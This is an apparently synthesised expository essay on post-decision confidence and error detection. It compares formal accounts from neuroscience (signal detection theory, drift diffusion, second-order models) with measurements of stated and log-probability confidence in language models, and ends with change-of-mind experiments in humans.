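# Post-decision confidence in brains and in language models

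## Confidence after a decision, and the terms needed to discuss it

Post-decision confidence is an estimate, formed after a choice, of the probability that the choice was correct. People often form such estimates without trying. A typist who hits the wrong key, for example, usually knows it at once. *What is left after an error?* reports that skilled typists catch and correct bad keystrokes even with their hands covered and the text hidden. In the speeded task of *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, participants got 18.3% of trials wrong and, when they rated their own responses, recognised only 69.1% of those errors. They were seldom unsure, and gave a "maybe" in just 4% of their ratings.

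A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce something that looks similar. For example, it might give the wrong year for a treaty and, when the user asks how sure it is, reply "about 40%". Neuroscientists have spent decades developing formal models of the typist's case. Some derive confidence from the signal that produced the choice, some include evidence that arrives after the choice, and others add a partly separate evaluation of the choice. Do these formal models help anyone interpret the 40%? The answer matters because people decide which outputs to check, and which to act on, partly by how sure the system appears.

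The research began with reaction times. Rabbitt (1966) timed people on tasks with four or ten possible responses and found that they corrected their errors 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than they made equivalent correct responses. They needed no outside signal to do so, and Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020) conclude in *Errors and Action Monitoring* that the signal must have been internal. Rabbitt later compared a decision to a committee that acts on an early count of votes and discovers its mistake as more come in. Research on error detection and research on confidence then developed separately, the first using easy tasks under time pressure and the second using hard tasks. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, argued that both depend on processing after the decision. They also pointed out that corrections can come within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the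 error and that people sometimes correct errors without becoming aware of them, so a corrected error is weak evidence that anyone noticed it. By 2025 researchers were testing language models with designs borrowed from this work. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) examined how a model's initial confidence relates to whether it changes its answer after advice from a second model, and *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) examined Rabbitt's subject, error correction, in language models. Much of the 2026 work comes from Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, so agreement between those papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent laboratories would be.

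### Being right, and knowing it

Psychologists distinguish type 1 performance, which is how well a person answers questions about the world, from type 2 performance, which is how well the person can tell whether those answers are right. A quiz contestant can answer most questions correctly and still be very bad at judging which of her answers are wrong.

The standard tools for measuring both come from signal detection theory. Suppose a task has two kinds of stimulus, S1 and S2: say, sentences taken from speech and sentences taken from writing. Each stimulus produces an internal response, a single number x, and noise makes that number vary from trial to trial. Over many trials each kind of stimulus therefore yields a bell curve of x values, and the theory in its simplest form gives both curves a standard deviation of 1. The observer answers S2 whenever x lies above a cut-off, the criterion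 c. The distance between the peaks of the two curves is d' ("d-prime"), and it measures how well the observer can tell the two kinds apart. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the formulas:

$$d' = z(HR) - z(FAR), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(HR) + z(FAR)\,]$$

Here HR, the hit rate, is the share of S2 stimuli that the observer calls S2. FAR, the false-alarm rate, is the share of S1 stimuli that the observer calls S2. The function z turns a proportion into a distance in standard deviations.

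An observer with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has z values of about 1 and −1, which gives a d' of 2 and a criterion (c) of 0. A second observer, who leans towards answering S2, has rates of 93% and 31%. The z values are then about 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is still 2 but c is −0.5. With equal numbers of each stimulus, the second observer is less accurate (about 81%, compared with 84%) but discriminates just as well, which is why the theory measures ability and leaning separately.

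Leaning toward one answer can be sensible. Servajean and Servajean told three language models that one of the two answers carried a high risk, and in most conditions the criterion, c, shifted so that the models gave that answer less often. For GPT-5, c was below −0.6 when the prompt made S1 the dangerous answer and above 0.6 when it made S2 dangerous.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Type 2 performance has two sides that people routinely confuse. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the actual rate of correct answers. If it rains on 60% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. To put a number on it, Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, group the answers by the probability attached to them and average the squared gaps:

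$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} N_j\,(f_j - \bar{c}_j)^2$$

where N is the total number of answers, N_j the number in group j, f_j the probability stated for that group and c̄_j the share of the group that was correct. Zero is perfect. Machine-learning papers more often report expected calibration error, which averages the size of the gaps without squaring them.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, regardless of the average confidence level. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers with confidence above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, as the cut-off moves through the whole scale. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.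 A value of 0.5 means confidence separates the two no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. AUROC can also be used for other pairs of outcomes, such as answers a model stands by and answers it withholds. When applied to correct and incorrect answers, it is often called type 2 AUROC, or AUROC2.

Suppose two systems are each right 75% of the time. System A reports 75% confidence on every question. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. System B reports 99% whenever it is right and 90% whenever it is wrong. It is poorly calibrated, since its average confidence is about 97%, far above its accuracy, and the answers it rates at 90% are never correct. But its AUROC is 1 because it gives every right answer a higher confidence than any wrong one.

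The Brier score, a popular measure that averages the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), slightly favours A, at 0.188 against 0.203 for B. For most purposes, though, B seems more useful. A user who learned B's habits could read 99% as "right" and 90% as "wrong" and never be mistaken, whereas no relabelling of A's reports would identify a single error. Someone outside the system can repair calibration, given enough answers of known correctness, because this only requires changing what the numbers mean. But any rescaling that keeps the reports in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged.

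### Why sensitivity has to be set against performance

The AUROC also has a weakness, because it rises when the task gets easier. Fleming and Lau explain this with the extreme case of someone who guesses at random between two options. Half of the guesses are right, but only by chance, so the person can't tell them from the errors, and having no type 1 sensitivity leaves them with no type 2 sensitivity either.

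Signal detection theory limits the AUROC that even an ideal observer can reach, and the limit rises with accuracy. If the observer has no bias towards either answer and its confidence grows with the distance between x and the criterion, the highest possible AUROC is about 0.58 when it is right 60% of the time, 0.71 at 75% and 0.86 at 90%. So a model with an AUROC of 0.80 on easy questions may be making worse use of its evidence than a model with 0.70 on hard ones.

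Meta-d' corrects for this. It is the d' that an ideal observer would have needed in order to produce the confidence ratings actually observed. Since it comes in the same units as d', dividing one by the other gives a measure of efficiency, the M-ratio:

$$M\text{-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A value of 1 means that the confidence rating reflects all the evidence used to make the choice. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 to mean that 30% of that evidence is lost by the time of the rating.

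The M-ratio can also exceed 1, as it does for System B. On a two-option task, B's AUROC of 1 at 75% accuracy is far above the ideal observer's 0.71. B's rating must have used information that its choice did not, because a choice based on that information could have switched to the other option whenever the first was wrong and scored 100%. This can happen when a choice is made early, as with the typist, whose finger moves before all the evidence is in. An M-ratio above 1 is one of the few purely behavioural hints that confidence draws on more than the choice did.

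Servajean and Servajean computed the M-ratio for three models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With 10,000 to 20,000 trials per estimate, the M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to about 0.90, all below 1. The AUROC largely followed d' (a rank correlation of 0.9). In one comparison, Mistral's model on the speech-or-writing task had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek's model on the positive-or-negative task. DeepSeek's AUROC was higher mainly because its task was easier for it.

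The M-ratio also has limitations. It suits two-option tasks but fits open-ended questions badly, it becomes erratic when d' is small, and recent work disputes the old belief that it is fully independent of task performance and bias. Yeung and Summerfield raise a deeper objection, that signal detection theory does not represent time. It treats the choice and the confidence rating as two uses of the same evidence, so it can show that extra information entered after the choice but cannot explain how.

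### What happens inside a transformer

The language models in these experiments are transformers, and a few facts about that design matter later. The description here follows the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, about sixty of them in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that many of the confidence experiments use. The numbers at a given token and layer are its activations. Each layer adds to what is already there and does not overwrite it:

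$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where h_ℓ is the list of numbers after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is that layer's computation. The running total goes by the name of the residual stream.

Attention passes information between tokens, letting each position draw on others in proportion to their relevance. In text-generating models, a mask blocks each position from using information from later ones. At the last position, the final layer produces a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The program picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

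The backward-only rule lets experimenters test whether a model evaluates its answer before being asked for its confidence. The post-answer token is the first token after the model's answer, usually a line break. Its activations can depend on the question and the answer, but not on a request for confidence that comes later in the text. If those activations hold information about how good the answer is, the model computed it before the request. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) built their experiments on this point in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

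Signal detection theory fits language models poorly in its treatment of noise. A person who sees the same faint stimulus twice may respond differently, and the theory relies on that variation. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) note in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* that a transformer given the same input produces the same logits. Any randomness enters only when the program picks a token. The researchers therefore obtained variation by using many images of equal difficulty that differed in irrelevant details, such as the position of visual elements.

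### Two kinds of confidence in a language model

Log-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. With two options, A and B, everything depends on the difference between their logits, LD, and the confidence in the chosen option is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|LD|/T}}$$

The temperature, T, is a constant that researchers fit on a separate set of questions to improve calibration. A logit difference of 2 gives a confidence of 88% when T is 1 and 73% when T is 2. Dividing every logit difference by the same T changes the two-option confidences but not their order, so the AUROC stays the same.

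Stated confidence, called verbal confidence in papers, is the number or word a model gives when asked how sure it is. The prompt may ask for a figure from 0 to 100 or a label such as "almost certain". Researchers can collect it even from models whose owners do not reveal token probabilities, which include many of the systems people use.

The two measures can disagree about the same answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, collected both from four models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Log-probability confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80. The AUROCs for stated confidence were lower, from 0.51 to 0.68, and the bottom of that range is close to chance (0.5). The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, the setting in which token probabilities are easiest to interpret. When a model reasons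 at length before answering, the probability of the final token is conditional on everything it has just written, and it is less clear what that probability measures.

### Looking for confidence in the activations

Behaviour alone cannot show where a confidence report comes from, so researchers also examine the network's activations. One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some quantity, such as whether the answer is correct, from the activations at a particular token and layer. If the probe succeeds on new examples, those activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Van Duijn and colleagues call this problem the causal gap.

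Steering tests more directly whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers find a direction in activation space that distinguishes, for example, high-confidence from low-confidence trials, add it to the activations while the model runs, and check whether the reported confidence goes up. The test needs a control, because a large enough change in almost any direction will alter the output.

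Patching copies activations from one run into another. In the textbook's example, a model completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", and a second run has the Colosseum in its place. The experimenter copies one activation from the first run into the second and measures how much of the probability of "Paris" returns:

$$\text{Effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

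A value near 1 means that restoring this activation alone is enough to recover the original answer. Values in between are harder to interpret because the information may be spread over many positions and layers, and restoring one of them leaves the rest corrupted.

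## Three formal accounts of where confidence comes from

A probe or a patch can locate a signal that tracks confidence, but interpreting the signal requires a theory of how it could arise. *Post choice information integration* (2015) describes a dispute between single-stage theories, in which information processing ends at the choice, and two-stage theories, in which it continues afterward. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, developed the idea of a separate evaluation and wrote all three accounts in one notation, which makes their differences easy to identify.

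The three accounts can be compared using a task in which an observer judges whether dots on a screen are moving left or right. The true direction d is −1 (left) or +1 (right), with equal chance. The observer has a noisy internal number, X_act, and gives the answer a, which is +1 (right) if X_act is positive and −1 (left) otherwise. Confidence is the probability that a equals d, given all the information available to the system judging confidence. That judgement uses a number called X_conf. In the first-order account, X_conf is the same as X_act. In the post-decisional account, it is X_act plus later evidence, and in the second-order account, it is a separate number that correlates with X_act.

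### First-order: one signal for choice and confidence

As in signal detection theory, the single signal x follows a bell curve, here centred on d with standard deviation σ. Since the two directions are equally likely, Bayes' rule makes the odds of "right" equal to the height of the "right" curve at x divided by the height of the "left" curve. Taking the logarithm turns that ratio into a difference between two exponents:

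$$\ln\frac{P(d=+1\mid x)}{P(d=-1\mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2x}{\sigma^2}$$

With σ = 1, the log-odds are 2x. Confidence in "right" is 0.65 for a weak signal of x = 0.3 and 0.88 for x = 1. Log-probability confidence in a language model follows the same formula, with the logit difference in place of 2x, so it is first-order by construction.

The drift diffusion model, which Ratcliff introduced in 1978 as a theory of memory retrieval, adds the time that signal detection theory leaves out. A running total starts at zero. At every moment the stimulus pushes it towards the true side at an average rate μ, the drift, while noise jostles it both ways. The observer answers when the total reaches a bound, at +B for "right" or −B for "left". After a time t the total follows a bell curve with mean μdt and variance σ²t, and the same subtraction gives

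$$\ln\frac{P(d=+1\mid x,t)}{P(d=-1\mid x,t)} = \frac{(x+\mu t)^2-(x-\mu t)^2}{2\sigma^2 t} = \frac{2\mu x}{\sigma^2}$$

Decision time cancels out of the log-odds. With a drift of 1 and unit noise, the log-odds are again 2x, so with bounds at 1 and −1 every decision has a confidence of 0.88, however long it took. The observer is also right 88% of the time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, as with System A.

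Confidence becomes informative once difficulty varies and the observer doesn't know how hard the current trial is. Suppose the drift is 2 on easy trials and 0.5 on hard ones, with the same bounds. Decisions are right 98% of the time on easy trials and 73% on hard ones. Slow decisions come disproportionately from hard trials, so a sensible observer becomes less confident as time passes. Decision time is therefore a legitimate cue within a first-order account, and finding that people feel less sure of slow answers is not evidence against such an account.

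The first-order account also explains why people typically become more confident in their correct answers and less confident in their errors as a stimulus gets stronger. Fleming and Daw call this the X-pattern, and they showed by simulation that all three accounts produce it. Although the pattern resembles self-monitoring, a first-order observer produces it without noticing any errors, simply by reading confidence from the distance between the sample and zero. When the signal centres on 0.5, samples on the wrong side of zero lie 0.64 from it on average. When the signal centres on 2, wrong samples are rare and lie only 0.37 from zero on average, because noise has to carry them much further to cross it. The average distance for samples on the correct side meanwhile grows from about 1.0 to about 2.1.

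The first-order account explains a good deal with few assumptions, and it fits the finding that neurons that predict an animal's choice often predict its confidence too. But it can't explain the typist. The sign of x determines the answer and the size of x determines the confidence, so confidence never drops below 0.5. Any evidence that would make the observer believe "left" would also have made it answer "left". A first-order system can be unsure, but if it picks the option it finds more likely, it can't then believe that it has made an error.

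The condition about picking the likelier option matters because an observer who especially wants to avoid one kind of mistake may not meet it. Such an observer may set the criterion at 0.6 and answer "left" at x = 0.4, with a confidence in "left" of only 0.31. GPT-5 shifted its criterion in this way when Servajean and Servajean's prompts made one answer dangerous. A system that does this rates its own answer as probably wrong, but it already had that low estimate when it answered and has learned nothing new since.

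### Post-decisional: the total keeps moving

Pleskac and Busemeyer (2010) added a second stage to the drift diffusion model. In their theory, two-stage dynamic signal detection, the observer settles on an answer when the total evidence reaches a bound. The total keeps changing after that, and the observer bases confidence on its value at some later time.

With the drift still at 1, the noise at one unit and the bound at 1, the observer answers "right" when the total reaches 1, with a confidence of 0.88. More evidence then lowers the total to −0.2, so the log-odds for "right" fall to −0.4 and confidence falls to 0.40. The observer now believes that the answer was probably wrong, although it was the more likely answer when it was given. The formula is the same, but the observer has applied it to a later total, which no longer determines the answer.

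Shekhar and Rahnev (2023), in *How Do Humans Give Confidence*, give the distribution of the total at a further time τ after it reaches the bound. It is a normal distribution with variance σ²τ, and its mean has moved from the bound towards the correct side by τ times the drift. With the numbers above, an error leaves the total one unit on the wrong side, and the drift then pulls it back at one unit per unit of time. The observer catches an error if the total has crossed to the correct side, which is the case for 24% of errors at τ = 0.5, 50% at τ = 1 and 76% at τ = 2. At each of these times, the observer wrongly doubts only about 2% of correct choices. Confidence becomes more sensitive the longer the observer waits, whereas a first-order observer gains nothing by waiting.

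After the stimulus has left the screen, later evidence can still come from information already received but not yet processed, like the cast but uncounted votes that revealed the mistake of Rabbitt's committee. It can also come from a continued search of memory. Navajas, Bahrami and Latham, in *Post-decisional accounts of biases in confidence*, favour the two-stage theory partly because researchers have applied it to general-knowledge questions and choices between valued goods as well as to perception.

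Their main concern is what happens when the second stage is biased. In the example, the later evidence added up to −1.2. An observer with a confirmation bias, who gives contrary evidence half its proper weight, would end at 0.4 instead of −0.2, with a confidence of 0.69 and no sense of having erred. The total may also decay towards zero as memory fades. If it shrinks from 1 to 0.5, confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.73, whether the answer was right or wrong. Navajas and colleagues link the first bias to overconfidence and the second to underconfidence. More processing after a choice therefore makes confidence more accurate only if that processing is unbiased.

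The post-decisional account is strongest at explaining why people reverse an answer moments after giving it, which a theory in which evidence processing ends at the choice cannot explain. It is weakest at explaining very fast error detection. Fleming and Daw doubt that evidence arriving in sequence can explain the fastest cases, and a process that runs in parallel with the choice would explain them better.

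### Second-order: judging one's own answer like someone else's

Fleming and Daw propose that one brain plays two roles, an actor and a rater, which they first describe as two people. The actor watches the dots and answers. The rater watches the same dots, hears the answer, and estimates the chance that it is correct. She can't observe the actor's impression of the dots, but she has her own, X_conf, and knows roughly how good the actor is.

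Formally, X_act and X_conf both centre on d. They have standard deviations σ_act and σ_conf and a correlation ρ, which reflects the noise they share, such as a flicker in the stimulus that misled actor and rater alike. Given X_conf and the answer "right", Bayes' rule splits the log-odds into two parts:

$$L = \ln\frac{P(X_{conf}\mid d=+1)}{P(X_{conf}\mid d=-1)} + \ln\frac{P(a=+1\mid X_{conf},\,d=+1)}{P(a=+1\mid X_{conf},\,d=-1)}$$

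The first part is the evidence from the rater's own impression, and it equals 2X_conf/σ²_conf by the earlier subtraction. The second part is the evidence from the actor's answer, that is, how much more likely the actor would be to answer "right" if the dots were moving right than if they were moving left.

To work out the second part, the rater has to infer X_act. For two correlated bell curves, once X_conf and d are known, X_act follows a narrower bell curve with mean m_d and standard deviation s:

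$$m_d = d + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{act}}{\sigma_{conf}}\,(X_{conf}-d), \qquad s = \sigma_{act}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The actor answers "right" whenever X_act is above zero, and the share of this curve above zero is Φ(m_d/s), where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. Putting the pieces together,

$$L = \frac{2X_{conf}}{\sigma_{conf}^2} + \ln\frac{\Phi(m_{+1}/s)}{\Phi(m_{-1}/s)}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

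For the answer "left" everything is mirrored.

If both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is zero, then m_d is d and s is 1. The actor answers "right" with probability 0.841 when the dots go right and 0.159 when they go left. The ratio is 5.3, its logarithm is 1.67, and so L = 2X_conf + 1.67. If the rater's impression is X_conf = −1, moderately in favour of "left", L is −0.33 and confidence in the answer is 0.42. The rater judges an error only slightly more likely than not, because an answer from someone who is right 84% of the time is strong evidence. With an impression of −0.5, the rater would still think the answer was probably correct. If the rater has no impression either way (X_conf = 0), confidence is 0.84, the actor's general accuracy.

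Raising the correlation, with unit noise throughout, gives the following.

| Correlation ρ | Confidence in "right" at X_conf = 0 | Confidence in "right" at X_conf = −1 | Share of errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.50 | cannot occur | 0% |

An error counts as detected here when confidence in the answer falls below 0.5. As the correlation rises, doubt at X_conf = −1 deepens (third column), but errors are detected less often (fourth column). Doubt deepens because the rater learns less from the answer that she didn't already know from X_conf, so the answer raises her confidence less. Detection becomes rarer because whatever misled the actor is more likely to have misled her too, so her impression disagrees with the answer less often. At a correlation of 1, with equal noise, the two never disagree and the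 model reduces to the first-order one.

The precision of the confidence signal matters at least as much as its independence from the decision signal. When the two signals are uncorrelated, halving the noise in the confidence signal (σ_conf) from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of detected errors from 57% to 94%.

This also explains why the M-ratio can lie on either side of 1. For an actor who is right 84% of the time, an ideal first-order observer reaches an AUROC of 0.80, which corresponds to an M-ratio of 1. A second-order rater with zero correlation and σ_conf = 1 reaches 0.92, so the M-ratio exceeds 1. At σ_conf = 2 the AUROC is 0.76 and the M-ratio falls below 1, because the rater's impression is so poor that, even combined with the actor's answer, it is less informative than the actor's own impression. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, ratios above 1 went together with error detection. They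 report that such ratios appear routinely in human data, and that other researchers had attributed them to estimation error.

A post-decisional system that loses no information can't have a ratio below 1, because it keeps all the evidence behind the choice and adds more. Servajean and Servajean measured ratios below 1 in language models. These ratios fit neither the pure first-order account nor the pure post-decisional one, because the models lost information between answering and rating their confidence.

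A second-order rater can also err because the formula uses its beliefs about σ_act, σ_conf and ρ, which may be mistaken. Suppose the rater in the example believes that the actor's noise is 0.5 when it is really 1. The answer's weight rises from 1.67 to 3.76, and at X_conf = −1 confidence is 0.85 instead of 0.42. The rater has the same evidence but misses the error because it overestimates the actor's ability. Fleming and Daw suggest that such mistaken beliefs are one source of systematic over- and underconfidence.

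### When an answer is evidence

The second part of the formula for L implies that a person's own answer should change what they believe about the world. Bayes' rule requires this when the system judging the choice can't see the signal behind it, because the answer is a one-bit report on that signal. Fleming and Daw therefore predicted that confidence ratings given after a decision should be lower on average than ratings given before it, and should better separate right answers from wrong ones.

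Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016) had people study anagrams, showed them a word, and asked whether it was the solution. Participants who decided before rating their confidence had better metacognitive sensitivity than those who rated first. Their average confidence was also lower, but that difference was not statistically significant. The result is less decisive than it seems, because people who rate after deciding also have more time to think, and the post-decisional account relies on that extra time.

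Fleming and colleagues (2015) avoided some of this difficulty by disturbing the motor system. They applied a magnetic pulse over the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, while people made hard visual judgements. A pulse that clashed with the person's response lowered confidence in correct answers, and one that matched it raised confidence, but accuracy stayed the same. Information about the action seems to have influenced confidence without passing through the visual evidence.

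The post-decisional account has no such effect, and the algebra shows why Fleming and Daw treat it as a special case of their own. Suppose that the later total is X_act + X_new, two equally noisy samples. Halve it, so that it centres on d like everything else, and call the result X_conf. Its standard deviation is σ_act/√2 and its correlation with X_act is 1/√2, so ρ equals σ_conf/σ_act. Put that into the expression for m_d and the d's cancel:

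$$m_d = d + (X_{conf}-d) = X_{conf}$$

The rater's best guess about X_act is then the same whichever way the dots were moving. The two probabilities in the second part of L are therefore equal, and the logarithm of their ratio is zero. The answer adds nothing to L because the total already contains everything that produced the answer. Setting X_new to zero makes the first-order account a special case in turn.

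The cancellation depends on perfect memory. If the early evidence fades while the later evidence comes in, ρ no longer equals σ_conf/σ_act, and the answer becomes informative again. Someone who has forgotten why she chose "right" still knows that she chose it, and she can reasonably use that as evidence. Fleming and Daw connect this with an experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon (2007), in which people judged the side towards which dots were moving and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates were biased towards the side they had picked.

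### Can one noisy stream explain the same data?

The second-order account's flexibility is a reason to be suspicious of it. A simpler alternative assumes that the system has only one stream of evidence and reads it out badly when rating confidence. The M-ratio then falls below 1 without a second stream.

Shekhar and Rahnev tested this by fitting 14 models to three sets of data. In the first, 59 people judged whether a grid held more Xs or Os. In the second, 20 people judged the tilt of a striped patch, and in the third, 45 judged the direction of moving dots. Each person completed between 1,600 and 3,500 trials. In the first two experiments, the best model was a single stream with noise that affected only the confidence rating and grew as confidence rose. In the third, the best was a model in which confidence depends only on the evidence for the chosen option. A new hybrid, which combined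 the noise with a contribution from how visible the stimulus was, then outperformed both models.

As far as the researchers knew, nobody had fitted the second-order model to real data before. It did not come out best in their comparison. When they simulated data from it and tried to recover the parameters they had used, they could not reliably recover at least one of them. If a model's parameters can't be recovered, researchers may not learn much about a person from fitting it, even if it fits well.

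But the comparison is weaker evidence against the other two accounts than it first appears. In the second and third experiments, people gave their answer and confidence rating in a single response, so there was no time between them for later evidence to arrive and no earlier answer to take into account. The confidence scale in the second experiment ran from 50% to 100%, so nobody could report that they were probably wrong. The comparison also left out the two-stage theory's predictions about timing, because the other models made none. The study therefore shows only that noisy readout of one stream does well on unhurried judgements where people have no way to report that they were wrong.

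An undated modelling note, *Part 2*, proposes that one stream can also handle error detection if we drop the assumption that the evidence fixes the choice. In this model, the criterion varies from trial to trial because of time pressure or clumsy movement. If the evidence is 0.5 in favour of "right" but the criterion has shifted to 0.8, the person presses "left". The evidence still favours "right", so confidence in the response is 0.27, and the person detects the error without any independent information.

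This fits the typist, whose errors are mostly slips. In the note's simulations, error detection is strong when the choice is noisy and the evidence is clean. When the evidence is noisy and the choice is clean, error detection disappears, and confidence in errors rises with stimulus strength, as confidence in correct answers does. A single stream of evidence can therefore reveal a slip of the hand but not a misperception, because the answer would be checked against the same faulty evidence that produced it.

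The two views are closer than their wording suggests. In the note's model, choice and confidence share the same evidence, and each adds its own noise. This produces two correlated, normally distributed values centred on the truth, and the second-order model starts from the same kind of pair. Even the zero-correlation example can be explained with one stream of evidence, if that evidence is perfect and both the hand and the confidence readout are noisy. For a fixed stimulus strength, the two models generate identical pairs of internal values over a wide range of settings, so answers and ratings alone can't show whether the confidence rating used extra information or the choice was made with extra noise. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to control one source of noise. Time pressure gives some control over the noise in people's responses, and in a language model the experimenter can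 remove the randomness in picking a token.

### What each account predicts for a language model

We can apply these accounts to a language model by treating the answer as the action and the logit difference between the options as the signal behind it. The network's computations at later positions, starting with the post-answer token, could supply either more evidence or a separate evaluation.

Error detection in a language model is evidence of more than first-order confidence only when the model gives its most probable answer and afterwards rates another answer as more likely. Chat programs usually sample their tokens, so they sometimes print an answer to which the network gave a lower probability than another. If the logits favour A over B by 1, sampling at a temperature of 1 prints B 27% of the time, and a first-order reading correctly gives that answer a confidence of 0.27. This case is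 equivalent to the jittering criterion and shows nothing beyond first-order confidence. Confidence below 50% isn't enough either when there are more than two options, since with four of them the best answer may deserve only 40%.

Any system has to know which answer it is rating, so a change in a model's confidence when it sees a different answer is little evidence for any one account. A better test is to ask the model how probable it is that option A is right, once with a record that it chose A and once without. In the second-order account, the record should raise the estimate, most of all when the later evaluation is poor. In the first-order account, and in a post-decisional one with perfect memory, the record should make no difference. Comparing the record with filler text of the same length would control for the extra processing that the additional tokens allow.

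The table below applies Fleming and Daw's reasoning to a language model that gives its most probable answer. They made a similar table for human behaviour.

| Account | Error detection | Dependence on log-probabilities | Effect of seeing its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | None. The model never rates another option above the one it chose. | Complete. Once log-probability is known, stated confidence adds nothing to the prediction of correctness. | None on the estimate of which option is right. |
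| Post-decisional | Yes, and more of it as processing after the answer continues. | Partial. The evidence behind the answer still counts in full, and later evidence can outweigh it. | None beyond the effect of extra processing, unless the early evidence has faded. |
| Second-order | Yes, if the later evaluation is accurate and does not simply repeat the first. | Partial, and possibly weak. Other internal signals predict correctness even with log-probability held fixed. | The estimate shifts towards the chosen option, most strongly when the later evaluation is noisy. |

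## Experiments on people who change their minds

Reaching for a target takes about half a second, so the hand's path can show a change of mind that a button press would miss. In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) used hand paths to test whether evidence keeps accumulating after a choice. Three people watched a patch of moving dots while holding the handle of a robotic device. As soon as they had judged whether the dots were drifting left or right, they moved the handle to a target on that side, and the dots vanished when the hand started moving. Each person completed 1,500 test trials, in which the share of dots moving together ranged from none to about half.

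On some trials the hand headed for one target, then swerved to the other. Most swerves corrected an error, and all three people were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the start. The criterion for counting a swerve was strict enough that only 2 in 400 trials met it when every dot moved the same way, which makes the task very easy.

People could improve on their choice even though the screen had shown them nothing new. Resulaj and colleagues attribute this to delays in the nervous system. Recordings from monkeys suggest that motion signals take around 220 milliseconds to reach the neurons that accumulate the evidence, and that a finished decision takes another 80 to start a movement. In the three participants, the total delay was 300–400 milliseconds. Motion shown during that last stretch came too late to influence the initial choice but could still overturn it.

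The randomness of the display allowed a direct test of why people changed their minds. Even when the dots drift rightward on average, chance makes the drift stronger at some moments than at others. Early fluctuations tended to favour the first choice, while those in the last few hundred milliseconds were largely unrelated to it. On trials where the hand swerved, the late fluctuations favoured the side where it ended up. People were therefore probably not rethinking old evidence or correcting a hand that had simply gone the wrong way, since neither would link the swerve to the last moments of the display. Because a computer generated the fluctuations at random, this link is nearly as good evidence of cause as a randomised experiment would give.

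People switched only when the evidence favoured the other answer by some margin. A model that used all the late evidence and then picked the likelier side predicted too many changes, and too late in the movement. The model that Resulaj and colleagues settled on adds a second bound, which the running total has to reach before a deadline for the person to switch. In all three people, that bound lay past zero but short of the opposite starting bound. In the earlier example, with bounds at 1 and −1 and a drift of 1, the total would have to fall from 1 to somewhere between 0 and −1, where confidence in the first answer is between 0.50 and 0.12. So people sometimes kept moving towards a target that was probably wrong on the evidence they had, perhaps because reversing the arm takes effort. Counting swerves therefore underestimates how often people came to doubt their answers.

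Three people is a small sample, even with 1,500 trials each, but *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* reports much the same behaviour in four more. Time pressure also matters, since two of the original participants made more accurate first choices and swerved less when they slowed down. Resulaj and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism can't explain every correction. It doesn't cover someone who confuses which target stands for which direction, and it would have to be extended to cover changes that depend on retrieving something from memory, as most answers to factual questions do.

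### One stream for choice and confidence

van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, repeated the task with four targets, one for each combination of direction and high or low confidence. A single movement therefore reported both, which removes the usual gap between answering and rating. They analysed four people, who completed between 5,000 and about 9,000 trials each.

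The participants changed their choice, their confidence or both on 2.0% to 8.8% of trials, and all four changed their confidence more often than their choice. The late fluctuations were also related to changes in confidence. The last 400 milliseconds or so of motion tended to support the choice before someone moved from low to high confidence, and to weaken or contradict it before a move from high to low.

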